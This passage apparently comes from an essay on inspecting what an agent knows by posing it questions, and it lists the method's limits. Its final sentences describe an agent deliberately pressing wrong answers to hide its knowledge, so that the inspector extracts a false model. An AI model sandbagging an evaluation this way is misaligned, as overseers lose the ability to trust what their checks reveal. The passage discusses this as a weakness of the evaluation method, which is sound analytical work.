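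Rare accidents would be hard to check this way, because even a competent agent may treat a one-in-a-thousand fault as impossible. As with the taxi driver and the numbered squares, the answers wouldn't reveal the agent's own concepts or what it would do if nobody gave it a goal. The guarantee also depends on the agent trying to succeed at each question. An agent that wanted to hide what it knew could press the wrong button on purpose, and the inspector would then extract a false model.
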